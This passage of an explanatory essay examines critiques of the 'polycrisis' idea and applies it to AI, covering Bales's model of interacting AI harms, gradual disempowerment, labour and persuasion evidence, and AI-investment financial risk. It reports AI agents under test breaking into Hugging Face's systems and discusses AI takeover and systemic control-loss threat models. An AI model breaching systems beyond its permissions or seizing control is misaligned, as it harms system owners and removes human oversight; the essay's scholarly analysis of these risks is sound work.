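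Lawrence and colleagues reply that Drezner has misrepresented them. A neo-Malthusian explanation gives too much weight to population growth and resource exhaustion, whereas they also discuss financial instability, political polarisation, great-power rivalry and nationalism. Nationalism and hostility to globalisation are the most important item in the feedback loops they draw for the coming decades. In one loop that does not depend on resource scarcity, they suggest that economic turmoil helps authoritarian populists win power, that these leaders cut their countries off from the world economy, and that the resulting hardship gives them more to blame on foreigners.

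The reply works for the definition of a polycrisis, which does not mention resources. It works less well for the 2015 paper on synchronous failure, which bases much of its argument on scarce farmland, population growth and the rising cost of extracting energy. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect future crises to be more biophysical in origin, and the crises of 2020 to 2023 don't fit that expectation closely. Europe ran short of gas because of a war and the response to it, although there was still plenty in the ground. The world had grain, but ships could not safely collect some of it.

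People don't usually fear that AI will exhaust resources, so the polycrisis idea would have little to offer on AI if it depended on Malthusian premises. It doesn't appear to depend on them, although anyone who applies the 2015 model to AI should check which of its stresses have a counterpart there.

### When crises dampen each other

The most useful objection may be the economist Noah Smith's. He argues that crises can also dampen each other and prompt people to adapt, so a list of problems that make each other worse is incomplete. Critics of this kind use the word "polysolutions" for responses to one crisis that also relieve another. For example, a country that builds wind farms because it no longer trusts Russia to supply gas also reduces its emissions.

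Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis may occasionally dampen another. Their slightly strained example is a stock market crash that knocks out communications and so slows panic selling. They think amplification is more common and more dangerous. Neither side can show which effect is typical by choosing examples, but the years after 2022 offer a reasonable test. If the crises had been strongly amplifying each other and nothing had counteracted them, prices should have kept rising and economies shrunk.

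On the whole this did not happen. American inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and had fallen to about 3% a year later. Euro-area inflation fell from 10.6% in October 2022 to just under 3% in October 2023. European wholesale gas, which had briefly cost more than €300 a megawatt-hour in August 2022, cost about €50 by the following February. World food prices fell by about a fifth in the year after March 2022. The world economy grew by roughly 3% in 2023, and the United States, where many forecasters had expected a recession, grew faster than in 2022. But the German economy, which had relied heavily on Russian gas, shrank slightly.

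Some of the relief came in the way Smith describes. High prices led European factories and households to use less gas, and sellers of liquefied gas sent their tankers to Europe. Shipping recovered and firms rebuilt their stocks. One crisis even eased another when China's Covid lockdowns helped reduce its imports of liquefied gas in 2022, leaving more for Europe. Europe was also lucky that the winter of 2022–23 was mild. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in inflation came from higher interest rates and how much from the repair of supply chains.

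The harm continued after prices fell in Europe. European buyers had outbid poorer countries for gas, which led to power cuts in Pakistan and Bangladesh. This resembles the export bans of 2008, when each government protected its own people at the expense of others. Higher interest rates helped to bring down inflation in rich countries but made debts harder to repay in poor ones. Prices were still rising, only more slowly, so families whose wages had not kept up in 2022 were still worse off in 2023.

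Smith's objection holds against any version of the idea that predicts a runaway process, and against diagrams that leave out balancing loops. It does not refute the claim that the pandemic and the war did more harm together than they would have done separately, because crises that make each other worse are still a polycrisis even if they end after two years.

Tooze wrote in 2022 that "the more successful we are at coping, the more the tension builds". He may be right about some cases. Governments that spent freely in 2020 had larger debts afterwards, and a fix that keeps a bad arrangement going can cause trouble later. As a general rule, though, the claim makes the theory very hard to test, since both a collapse and a recovery would support it. It would be more convincing if he named the tension in advance and suggested a way to measure it.

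Commodity prices have since had another shock, separate from the aftermath of 2022. Phenomenal World's *The Polycrisis* says the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran set off "the mother of all commodity-supply shocks". Because this war is a new trigger, high prices after it do not show that the earlier crises were still reinforcing each other. The same page reports that the shock is speeding up the move away from fossil fuels, which is the kind of adaptation Smith has in mind.

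### Capitalism as the common cause

Critics on the left have nearly the opposite complaint, that the word makes a single problem look like many. Farwa Sial argued in 2023 that talk of a polycrisis hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles, and she associated the word with the elites who meet at Davos. Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, objects that the concept "replaces structural explanations with a profusion of empirical data". On this view, Tooze describes bond yields and gas pipelines in detail but does little to explain why such things keep going wrong.

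The economist Thomas Palley gave the argument its clearest form in July 2026, in *Capitalism and the polycrisis* (Palley, 2026). He lists six crises: economic instability and stagnation, inequality, the rapid advance of AI and robotics, a drift towards fascism, American militarism with its risk of nuclear war, and ecological catastrophe. He asks whether they are "bad apples" or the product of a "bad barrel". On the first view, they are six separate problems that may aggravate each other. AI might increase inequality, for example, and inequality might help the far right. On the second, capitalism produces all six. Palley holds the second view and puts Tooze among those who hold the first.

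Palley is claiming a common cause and Tooze is claiming interaction. These claims are compatible. Capitalism could make all six crises more likely, and the crises could then make one another worse, so Palley's evidence for a common cause would not rule out interaction. The disagreement still has practical consequences. If there is a common cause, a government that treats each crisis separately will never finish, and Palley worries that the bad-apples view leaves the ideal of the free market unchallenged.

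Some of his cases are fairly persuasive. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have often resisted limits on them, and unequal ownership of wealth is nearly a defining feature of capitalism. Others are much less persuasive. It is hard to see how capitalism caused the pandemic, or how it explains the invasion of Ukraine better than Putin's aims do. Environmental damage has also happened without capitalism, as when Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton.

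Timing also makes it hard to treat capitalism as the common cause. A researcher can test for a common cause by comparing periods when the suspected cause was strong with periods when it was weak. Capitalism has been present in most rich countries for well over a century, so its presence cannot explain why crises bunched together in 2008 or 2022. Palley partly avoids this problem by saying that the neoliberal era, from 1980 onwards, brought the polycrisis to the surface. But the oil shocks and stagflation of the 1970s came earlier, when governments controlled banks, prices and trade more tightly. Palley also defines a crisis differently from the Cascade Institute, as a development that threatens the system's ability to reproduce itself. Inequality may meet that definition, but the institute would class it as a stress because it grows slowly.

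Tooze had already replied to this kind of criticism in *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, before Palley's essay appeared. He argues that most of the classic theories of capitalism date from the first half of the twentieth century, before most of the growth in carbon emissions, and he doubts that they extend to a situation with no precedent. "Capitalocentrism", a term he draws from the work of the feminist geographers who write as J. K. Gibson-Graham, is the habit of explaining everything through capitalism. Gibson-Graham had worried that this habit makes people underestimate their power to change things, while Tooze worries that it makes them underestimate how badly things could go.

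He also admits that polycrisis is a "weak theory" and says this is deliberate. He thinks the word's vagueness is useful because it reminds people how little they understand. That is a reasonable defence of a word for essayists, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose a policy. Lawrence and colleagues, by contrast, want a precise concept that can support research.

*Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* takes a middle position. It combines Marxist political economy with the study of complex systems, and uses the European Union as its example. It argues that the dominance of neoliberal ideas limits how the EU can respond to its crises, whatever started them. If so, capitalism matters mainly through its effect on how well governments can cope. For example, a rule that restricts public borrowing affects how much a government can do about a pandemic or a war, even though it caused neither.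 This is easier to check than the claim that capitalism caused all the crises, because researchers can compare governments that faced the same shock under different rules.

Tooze came to doubt the word "polycrisis" in September 2025, though he still found it apt for particular regions. He worried that talk of crisis can turn into panicky arm-waving if nobody specifies the drivers and their relative weight, and that this invites crude populist answers. He thus partly agreed with Sial and Palley, who wanted a named cause, but he pointed to powerful individuals and their networks, while they point to a system.

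Palley's objection bears more directly on AI than the others do, because it is about a single driver behind many crises. He treats AI as a product of capitalism. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would treat AI as the driver and count unemployment, cyberattacks and political conflict among its products. Both could be right, since competition for profit may push companies to develop AI quickly, and fast progress in AI may then disrupt everything else. But the pace of AI progress would be much easier to test as a common cause than capitalism, because it changes within months and researchers can measure it at least roughly. They can then check whether the crises speed up and slow down with it.

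## A threat model in which AI harms worsen each other

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the most direct attempt to apply the idea of a polycrisis to AI. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, unemployment and easier access to dangerous weapons, and these make one another worse until they cause an existential catastrophe. The harms have a common cause, like Palley's six crises, and they also amplify each other, like Tooze's. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dictatorship that never ends.

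Bales argues only that such an outcome is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers examine possible failures without having to show that they will happen. An argument with several steps can rarely support a stronger conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of causing many serious harms, that those harms have a 50% chance of interacting strongly, and that the interaction has a 5% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2%. Few people would call that likely, but most would want the risk studied.

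### Assumptions and claims

Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, and that governments, companies and other human institutions will share power, as they did even when the United States had no rival after the Cold War. He also assumes that change will be fast but slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. This excludes a transformation within days or weeks. Finally, he assumes that AI agents will be common but that none will pursue a goal without limit, as in the thought experiment where an AI conquers the world to make paperclips. Under these assumptions, he expects AI to improve rapidly and spread through the economy, the armed forces and research.

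The assumptions rule out, at least at first, the best-known AI disaster, in which one extremely powerful system suddenly seizes control. Bales asks whether a world fairly similar to today's could still suffer a disaster. The assumptions don't have to hold throughout, so power could start out widely shared and become highly concentrated.

He then divides the argument into three claims. One of them, HARMS, is that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways. The harms have to be divided in a natural and useful way, since otherwise disinformation could count as seven harms, one for each day of the week. Bales lists four harms from deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and the spread of weapons. Three others require no malice: accidents, lower wages and higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. HARMS can be true without all seven, as long as enough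 of them occur.

Bales used evidence available up to 15 February 2025, and some of it is already out of date. He called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. He thought AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as human writing, but in conversation AI now seems more persuasive than people. Both changes strengthen HARMS. He also judged that language models probably did not yet add much to the risk of biological weapons, although they matched experts on some tests. That judgement is harder to update, because a good test score does not show how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

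INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales mentions some direct links between pairs of harms. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. But he relies mainly on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others.

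CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total harm, after interactions, is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales notes that he could have made this claim stronger by requiring that the catastrophe would not have occurred without the interactions. As it stands, all three claims could be true even if one of the harms would have been enough by itself.

### How AI could weaken society's response

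Bales describes four ways AI harms could reduce the capacity to respond. One is by undermining the social contract. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people will compete for elite positions, to escape relative poverty and to gain a share of power. Those who fail may turn against the existing elite, and can draw support from others alienated by inequality. Bales takes this argument from Peter Turchin and from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who expect the result to be chronic instability and sometimes attempted coups.

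AI harms could also exhaust society's resources. Officials, engineers and doctors who are dealing with cyberattacks or a laboratory leak cannot do other work. Bales gives the example of Covid-19, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. A long series of disasters may also wear people down until they stop preparing for the next one.

He also describes a possibility he calls elite inaction. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may notice AI's harms less and have less reason to use their power to stop them. This argument seems more convincing for unemployment than for cyberattacks or epidemics. Private hospitals also need electricity, and hackers looking for money will often prefer rich targets.

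Finally, AI could degrade what Bales calls the epistemic environment, meaning the conditions under which people find things out and decide whom to believe. Disinformation could leave people with false beliefs or make them distrust reliable sources, while rapid change makes it harder to stay informed. People might then be unable to agree on what AI is doing to them, let alone on a remedy.

Inequality, distrust and elite indifference are slow stresses, so much of what Bales describes is closer to the first stage of synchronous failure than to a polycrisis. The situation becomes a polycrisis only if sudden harms, such as a wave of cyberattacks and a bank run, strike the weakened society and then worsen each other.

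### Three routes to catastrophe

The route Bales calls extreme power concentration begins with unequal access to AI. A few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits, they use autonomous weapons and surveillance to protect their position, and the institutions that might restrain them are too weak or divided to act. The result could be totalitarian states, monopolies with vast political power or a world run by two or three governments. If any of these outcomes lasted, it could destroy humanity's long-term potential even if nobody died.

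In systemic control loss, people hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. The AI systems then pursue their owners' narrow interests, or easily measured targets such as GDP, instead of what people care about. This can happen without any system rebelling. People may find it hard to intervene because they have lost the necessary skills, can't tell what is causing the problem, or would fall behind anyone who kept using AI.

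The remaining route is AI takeover, which the assumptions had set aside. Critics doubt that an AI system will be powerful or power-hungry enough to seize control of a healthy society. Bales replies that a society in a polycrisis might already have given AI systems a great deal of power, and would be worse at spotting and resisting a takeover attempt. He offers this only as a reason to think a takeover more likely during a polycrisis, not as an independent argument for expecting one.

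Interaction plays a different part in each route. It makes takeover easier, but someone who thinks takeover is impossible for other reasons need not change their mind. Bales accepts that competition alone could cause control loss, without a polycrisis. Unequal access alone could also concentrate power, although disinformation and weak institutions would make this harder to reverse. So the case for worrying about these outcomes does not depend on INTERACTION, and evidence that they are likely would not show that AI harms amplify each other.

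### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In these, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative model is very nearly the stress-and-trigger model applied to AI, and Kasirzadeh draws on some of the same network theory, including the work of Buldyrev and colleagues.

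Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Old disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

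Kasirzadeh supplies a trigger and a sequence of events, which Bales's more general mechanisms lack. She also concludes that a network of bodies should monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But her scenario is not evidence for the hypothesis, because she chose each event to make the next one worse. A cyberattack that could black out three continents might also do most of the damage by itself, even in a well-functioning society.

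In her account, disruptions from different AI systems amplify each other as they spread, but her short definition of the accumulative hypothesis requires only that small disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience. Even if the disruptions did not affect each other, each could take away a little resilience, and the combined loss could leave society fragile when the trigger came.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the damage might be permanent. It argues that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a cruel ideology needs enough living followers to sustain it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP. If AI takes over the work, an economy could grow and a state could stay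 strong while neglecting most of its citizens. The paper compares this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

"Gradual Disempowerment" examines the economy, culture and the state separately and argues that each could drift away from human interests independently. The drift has a common cause, because people in all three systems have the same incentive to replace human effort with something cheaper or better. Interactions between the systems can then make it worse. For instance, companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, citizens come to depend on the state while it stops depending on them.

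Gradual disempowerment can happen without interaction between harms, but interaction would make it harder to stop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the idea to a single chain with no feedback loops, from more capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic necessities.

Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly with the Cascade Institute's definition of a crisis, because it can happen without any sudden event. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy booms and many people live comfortably while gradually losing influence. The researchers think this could still end in an existential catastrophe. An early-warning system designed to detect crises might therefore miss it.

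### From lost jobs to weaker government

Bales's argument about the social contract depends on lost jobs leading to inequality and unrest, which then weaken government. The best evidence on jobs so far comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among people aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers had widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

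A gap of this kind compares employment in two groups, so it can appear even when nobody is out of work. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads ten people to take jobs in the second instead of the first. Employment is then 90 in the first and 110 in the second, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. The real situation is probably worse than this, but the 19% figure doesn't measure how many people AI has left unemployed.

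AI may not be the only cause of the gap either. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That date slightly weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT appeared only that November, when central banks had already been raising rates for months. But the US Federal Reserve cut rates three times between September and December 2025, and the gap continued to grow. AI is probably reducing opportunities for some young workers, but this is far from the mass unemployment that Bales has in mind.

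The link from automation to inequality has good historical support. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Bales cites, estimated in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) that automation of routine work accounts for 50–70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades. AI might not repeat this pattern, because it can also do well-paid office work. It could narrow the income gap between lawyers and cleaners while widening the gap between workers and the owners of AI systems.

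Whether inequality causes unrest is much less clear. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti (1996), in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment*, studied 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that more unequal countries were less stable. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found no such link between income inequality and the outbreak of civil wars after 1945. They found that poverty mattered much more, and interpreted it mainly as a sign of a weak state. If so, part of the causation runs from weak government to violence, the reverse of Bales's chain. The two studies measured different things, and neither looked at inequality that had risen quickly because of a new technology.

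Better evidence comes from the Swing riots of the early 1830s, when English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found more riots in parishes where farmers had adopted the machines. It used differences in soil, which affected how useful the machines were, to check that the machines caused the riots. It also found that the machines increased rioting less where workers could find other jobs, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor. This is close to evidence that harms interact, since one hardship increased the effect of another, though only one of the two came from the new technology.

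What happened after the riots does not support the last link in the chain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that places near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year. The British state also punished the rioters harshly and did not become weaker. Mass unemployment in the 1930s led to a larger federal government in the United States and to dictatorship in Germany. Bales remarks that instability could first weaken a state and then open the way for an authoritarian takeover that makes it strong, which is similar to the German case. That would still be terrible, but it would concentrate power rather than leave a government too weak to respond.

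Turchin's theory gives one reason to take even a modest fall in employment seriously. In his view, frustrated would-be elites lead revolts, and young graduates who expected a profession but cannot get a first job fit that description. For now this is speculation, and most of them may find other work.

Even if every link held, the chain would be a domino effect, which is not enough to establish INTERACTION. INTERACTION also requires the weakened government to handle some other AI harm worse than it otherwise would have. Researchers could look for this by comparing regions that suffer similar cyberattacks at about the same time, so that AI is equally advanced in each case. If regions with heavier job losses recovered more slowly despite being no worse prepared beforehand, that would give Bales's mechanism some direct support.

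### From persuasion to a failure to agree

Evidence that AI is highly persuasive has become much stronger since Bales wrote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved people about 13 points further towards its position than a neutral chat did. Randomly chosen online workers moved them 4.7 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. In the other experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

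AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner had made things up, which is a good reason to worry about disinformation.

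In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has little long-term effect, but the effect might be greater on people who talk to AI every day. Outside a study, however, few people will spend a quarter of an hour being lobbied by a stranger's chatbot, and rival campaigns can use the same systems.

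AI can change people's opinions without making agreement impossible. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who spoke to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who spoke to people. This suggests that AI does not inevitably harden people in their existing views. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Persuasive AI could unite people around accurate or false beliefs, or it could divide them, depending largely on who runs the systems and whether people hear from more than one side.

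Bales himself notes that disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results by early 2025. Mobile internet, an older technology, offers some evidence about trust. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines data on its spread with surveys of more than 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of governments fell as access grew, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell partly because people learned about real corruption. Some distrust is therefore a sign that people are better informed, and a study of AI that measured only trust would miss this.

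The link from distrust to a poor response is the best supported part of this chain. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries. Trust in government and in other people predicted which countries would do well, but official scores for pandemic preparedness did not. If the relationship is causal, they estimated, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have reduced infections by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people might have reduced them by about 40%.

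There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people and that distrust does harm in an emergency, but very little evidence linking the two. Nobody has yet shown that persuasive AI makes a whole society more distrustful or less able to decide what to do. It would help to follow the same communities over several years and measure both what they believe and whether they can agree on practical matters, such as vaccination or a local budget.

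### AI as a source of coping capacity

Bales sets aside most of the ways AI could help, and the ways its harms could dampen each other, because he is interested in the scenarios where AI goes most severely wrong and expects the harms to dominate in those. He acknowledges that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, detect phishing and disinformation, or make governments more capable. He also notes that a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms.

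This is reasonable for someone who wants to describe a possible disaster, but it affects INTERACTION more than it seems to. Suppose a government has 100 engineers for digital emergencies. A wave of cyberattacks would need 70 of them and a failure of hospital software would need 50, so the government can cope with either but not both. If AI tools let each engineer do 50% more work, the team can do the work of 150 and handle both emergencies at once. The two harms still happen, but they no longer make each other worse. Bales's main mechanism works through the capacity to respond, so anything that increases this capacity weakens the interaction.

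Defence against cyberattacks is one area where this could happen. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted flaws, and the systems found 54 and repaired 43. But getting a fix installed is often harder than finding the flaw. Bales mentions the WannaCry attack of 2017, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. AI will add less to coping capacity if hospitals still run old software and have nobody with the time to update it.

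Forecasting has made clearer progress. *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds* (Grey Nearing and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model trained to predict floods on rivers that have no measuring stations, many of them in poor countries. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Five days is long enough to move people and food. But floods follow physical laws and leave long records, so there is less reason to expect AI to predict a coup or a bank run this well.

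Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to bring real benefits to public administration, including less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services, but they think these benefits could hide citizens' loss of influence. A state that can predict and prevent unrest has more capacity in one sense, but less need to deal with whatever made people angry. Claims that AI increases capacity should therefore specify whose, because AI could help a government survive while making everyone else less able to protect themselves from that government.

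AI seems likely to increase coping capacity in some places and reduce it in others. Rich countries with competent governments will probably use it for defence and planning, while poor countries may face AI-driven attacks and lose export jobs before they get much help. Bales's argument is most convincing for places where the harms arrive before the benefits.

### People who push back

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Bales, but in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the arguments most like Bales's, those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they include only feedbacks that reinforce the danger. In his view, they treat people as onlookers while technology carries society towards disaster. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, as the English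 machine-breakers did, and as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike partly to demand rules on AI.

Jedlička's charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes how a society could become less able to correct itself. Kulveit and colleagues directly consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and give reasons for doubt. But neither account explains in much detail how resistance might succeed, and Jedlička is right that this makes the slide towards catastrophe look smoother than history suggests.

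He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, while the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. If he is right, AI will not weaken every society at the same time or in the same way. Some could then help the others, which Homer-Dixon and colleagues fear will be impossible in a tightly connected world.

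Resistance to AI can also worsen a crisis. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any such system exists. A movement against AI might win laws that slow automation and protect jobs, but it might also divide a country so bitterly that its government could not respond to a cyberattack or an epidemic. The movement would then be part of the unrest that Bales warns about.

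## AI investment, electricity and credit

The harms in Bales's model come from what AI systems do or what people do with them. Spending on building AI could also cause a crisis, however capable the systems turn out to be. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to buy chips and build data centres, so how well these companies do increasingly affects lenders and electricity suppliers.

### How the Cascade Institute classifies AI

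The Cascade Institute has published two lists of the slow stresses that weaken the world's main systems, and both include AI as a separate stress. One of them, an undated list of twelve that the institute calls preliminary, ends with the spread of large language models. That entry covers lost jobs, cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and accidents in automated systems, but not investment or electricity.

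Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, expanded the list to fourteen stresses. They think AI puts stress on infrastructure first, and then on the economy, energy, food, world order, and social order and governance. These are six of the nine systems the institute now uses. Climate heating also affects six, and no stress affects more, but the researchers note that the count measures breadth, not severity.

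The 2025 entry covers electricity and water for data centres. Its discussion of finance covers only how financial firms might use AI, not what they would lose if AI companies failed.

Neither list includes AI as a trigger, because both contain only stresses. Lawrence and colleagues give growing financial interconnection as an example of a stress, and the bursting of an asset bubble as an example of an event that is not one. By that reasoning, the build-up of AI debt would be a stress and a crash in AI shares could be a trigger.

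### Collins's study of Canadian finance

Collins (2026), one of the three researchers, has since looked at the financial risks. His *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* draws on published research, official reports and news coverage. He does not estimate how likely each risk is or how strongly one affects another, so the study is best read as a survey of possible links.

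He sorts the risks into three groups. Operational risks come from relying on AI and the infrastructure that supports it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, so a long outage at one of them could disrupt several Canadian banks at once. Diesel generators can keep a data centre running for hours, but a major grid failure could last days or weeks. This kind of dependence has already caused some harm. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banking and payments in the region.

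Investment risks come from owning shares in AI companies or lending to them. Seven American technology companies make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a pension fund that tracks the index has a large stake in AI. Canadian institutions also lend directly. In July 2025, for example, one pension fund lent $225 million for a data centre in Ontario.

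Collins's "downstream" risks reach finance through politics and the wider economy. They include unemployment, disinformation, a war over Taiwan (where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips) and local opposition to data centres. He cites a finding that such opposition blocked or stalled at least $156 billion of American projects in 2025.

To show how these risks could combine, Collins describes a drought in a region with many data centres. Water for cooling runs short just as air conditioning strains the grid. Data centres cut back, and banks that rely on them provide worse service. The public notices how much water the industry uses, and governments restrict new projects. Investors then lower their forecasts for the industry, its share prices fall, and the fall spreads through the stock market.

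The early steps are believable. In 2021, Google's data centres used 29% of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. But a regional drought would probably not change investors' view of the whole industry, because companies can move computing work elsewhere and build their next data centre somewhere wetter. Collins also leaves out balancing effects. If governments stopped new projects, for example, demand for water and power would grow more slowly.

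### Spending, power and chips

Collins reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. After the companies' first-quarter results, the *Financial Times* put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again.

Much of this money goes into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Collins cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres could use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their recent consumption. He also cites a forecast that American data centres will use 325–580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up to 12% of the country's electricity. The difference between the low and high figures is about what 29 large nuclear reactors would produce running all year, so a utility that plans for the wrong figure could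 have far too much generating capacity or far too little.

Collins also reports that data centres could use 14% of Canada's electricity by 2030. This figure assumes that developers build every planned project, but they often apply to several utilities for one project and may never build some projects.

Data centres already seem to be raising the cost of power in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays generators to be available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion in these payments for 2025–26. Much of the $9.3 billion came from forecasts of demand, so customers may be paying partly for data centres that will never be built.

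Memory chips connect AI to other industries in a similar way. Makers such as SK hynix and Micron have sold most of their output for years ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. Micron has said the memory used with AI chips takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so each extra unit for AI displaces several that could have gone into phones, cars or laptops. In December 2025, Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers.

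High laptop prices do not amount to a crisis, and high prices give chipmakers a reason to build more factories. But those factories take years to build, and some could open just after demand for AI falls.

### Who is lending

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres from profits, but they now borrow much more. National Herald's *IMF warns debt-fuelled AI boom could trigger financial market turmoil* cites figures from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), showing that these companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from under 1% to about 10% in two years.

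Another source of money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Collins quotes Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who expects private credit to provide much of the debt for AI infrastructure and worries about how it will perform under stress. The New Arab reports that several large managers of private credit funds, including Blackstone and KKR, have already limited withdrawals because investors fear that borrowers will not repay. Those fears concern loan quality in general, so they are not evidence that data-centre loans are failing.

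The IMF has also become more worried about circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI developer that then buys computing or chips from it. In April the IMF (2026) expected an AI slowdown to have a "modest" effect on financial stability. By October it considered a fall in AI asset prices one of the main risks to markets, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

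The October report examined 14 deals made since 2023. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, they involved about $300 billion in shares, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promises to buy services or chips. Adding these figures together would be misleading because they represent different kinds of exposure. A company that promises to spend $100 billion on computing over ten years has not borrowed that amount, though its supplier may have borrowed money because of the promise.

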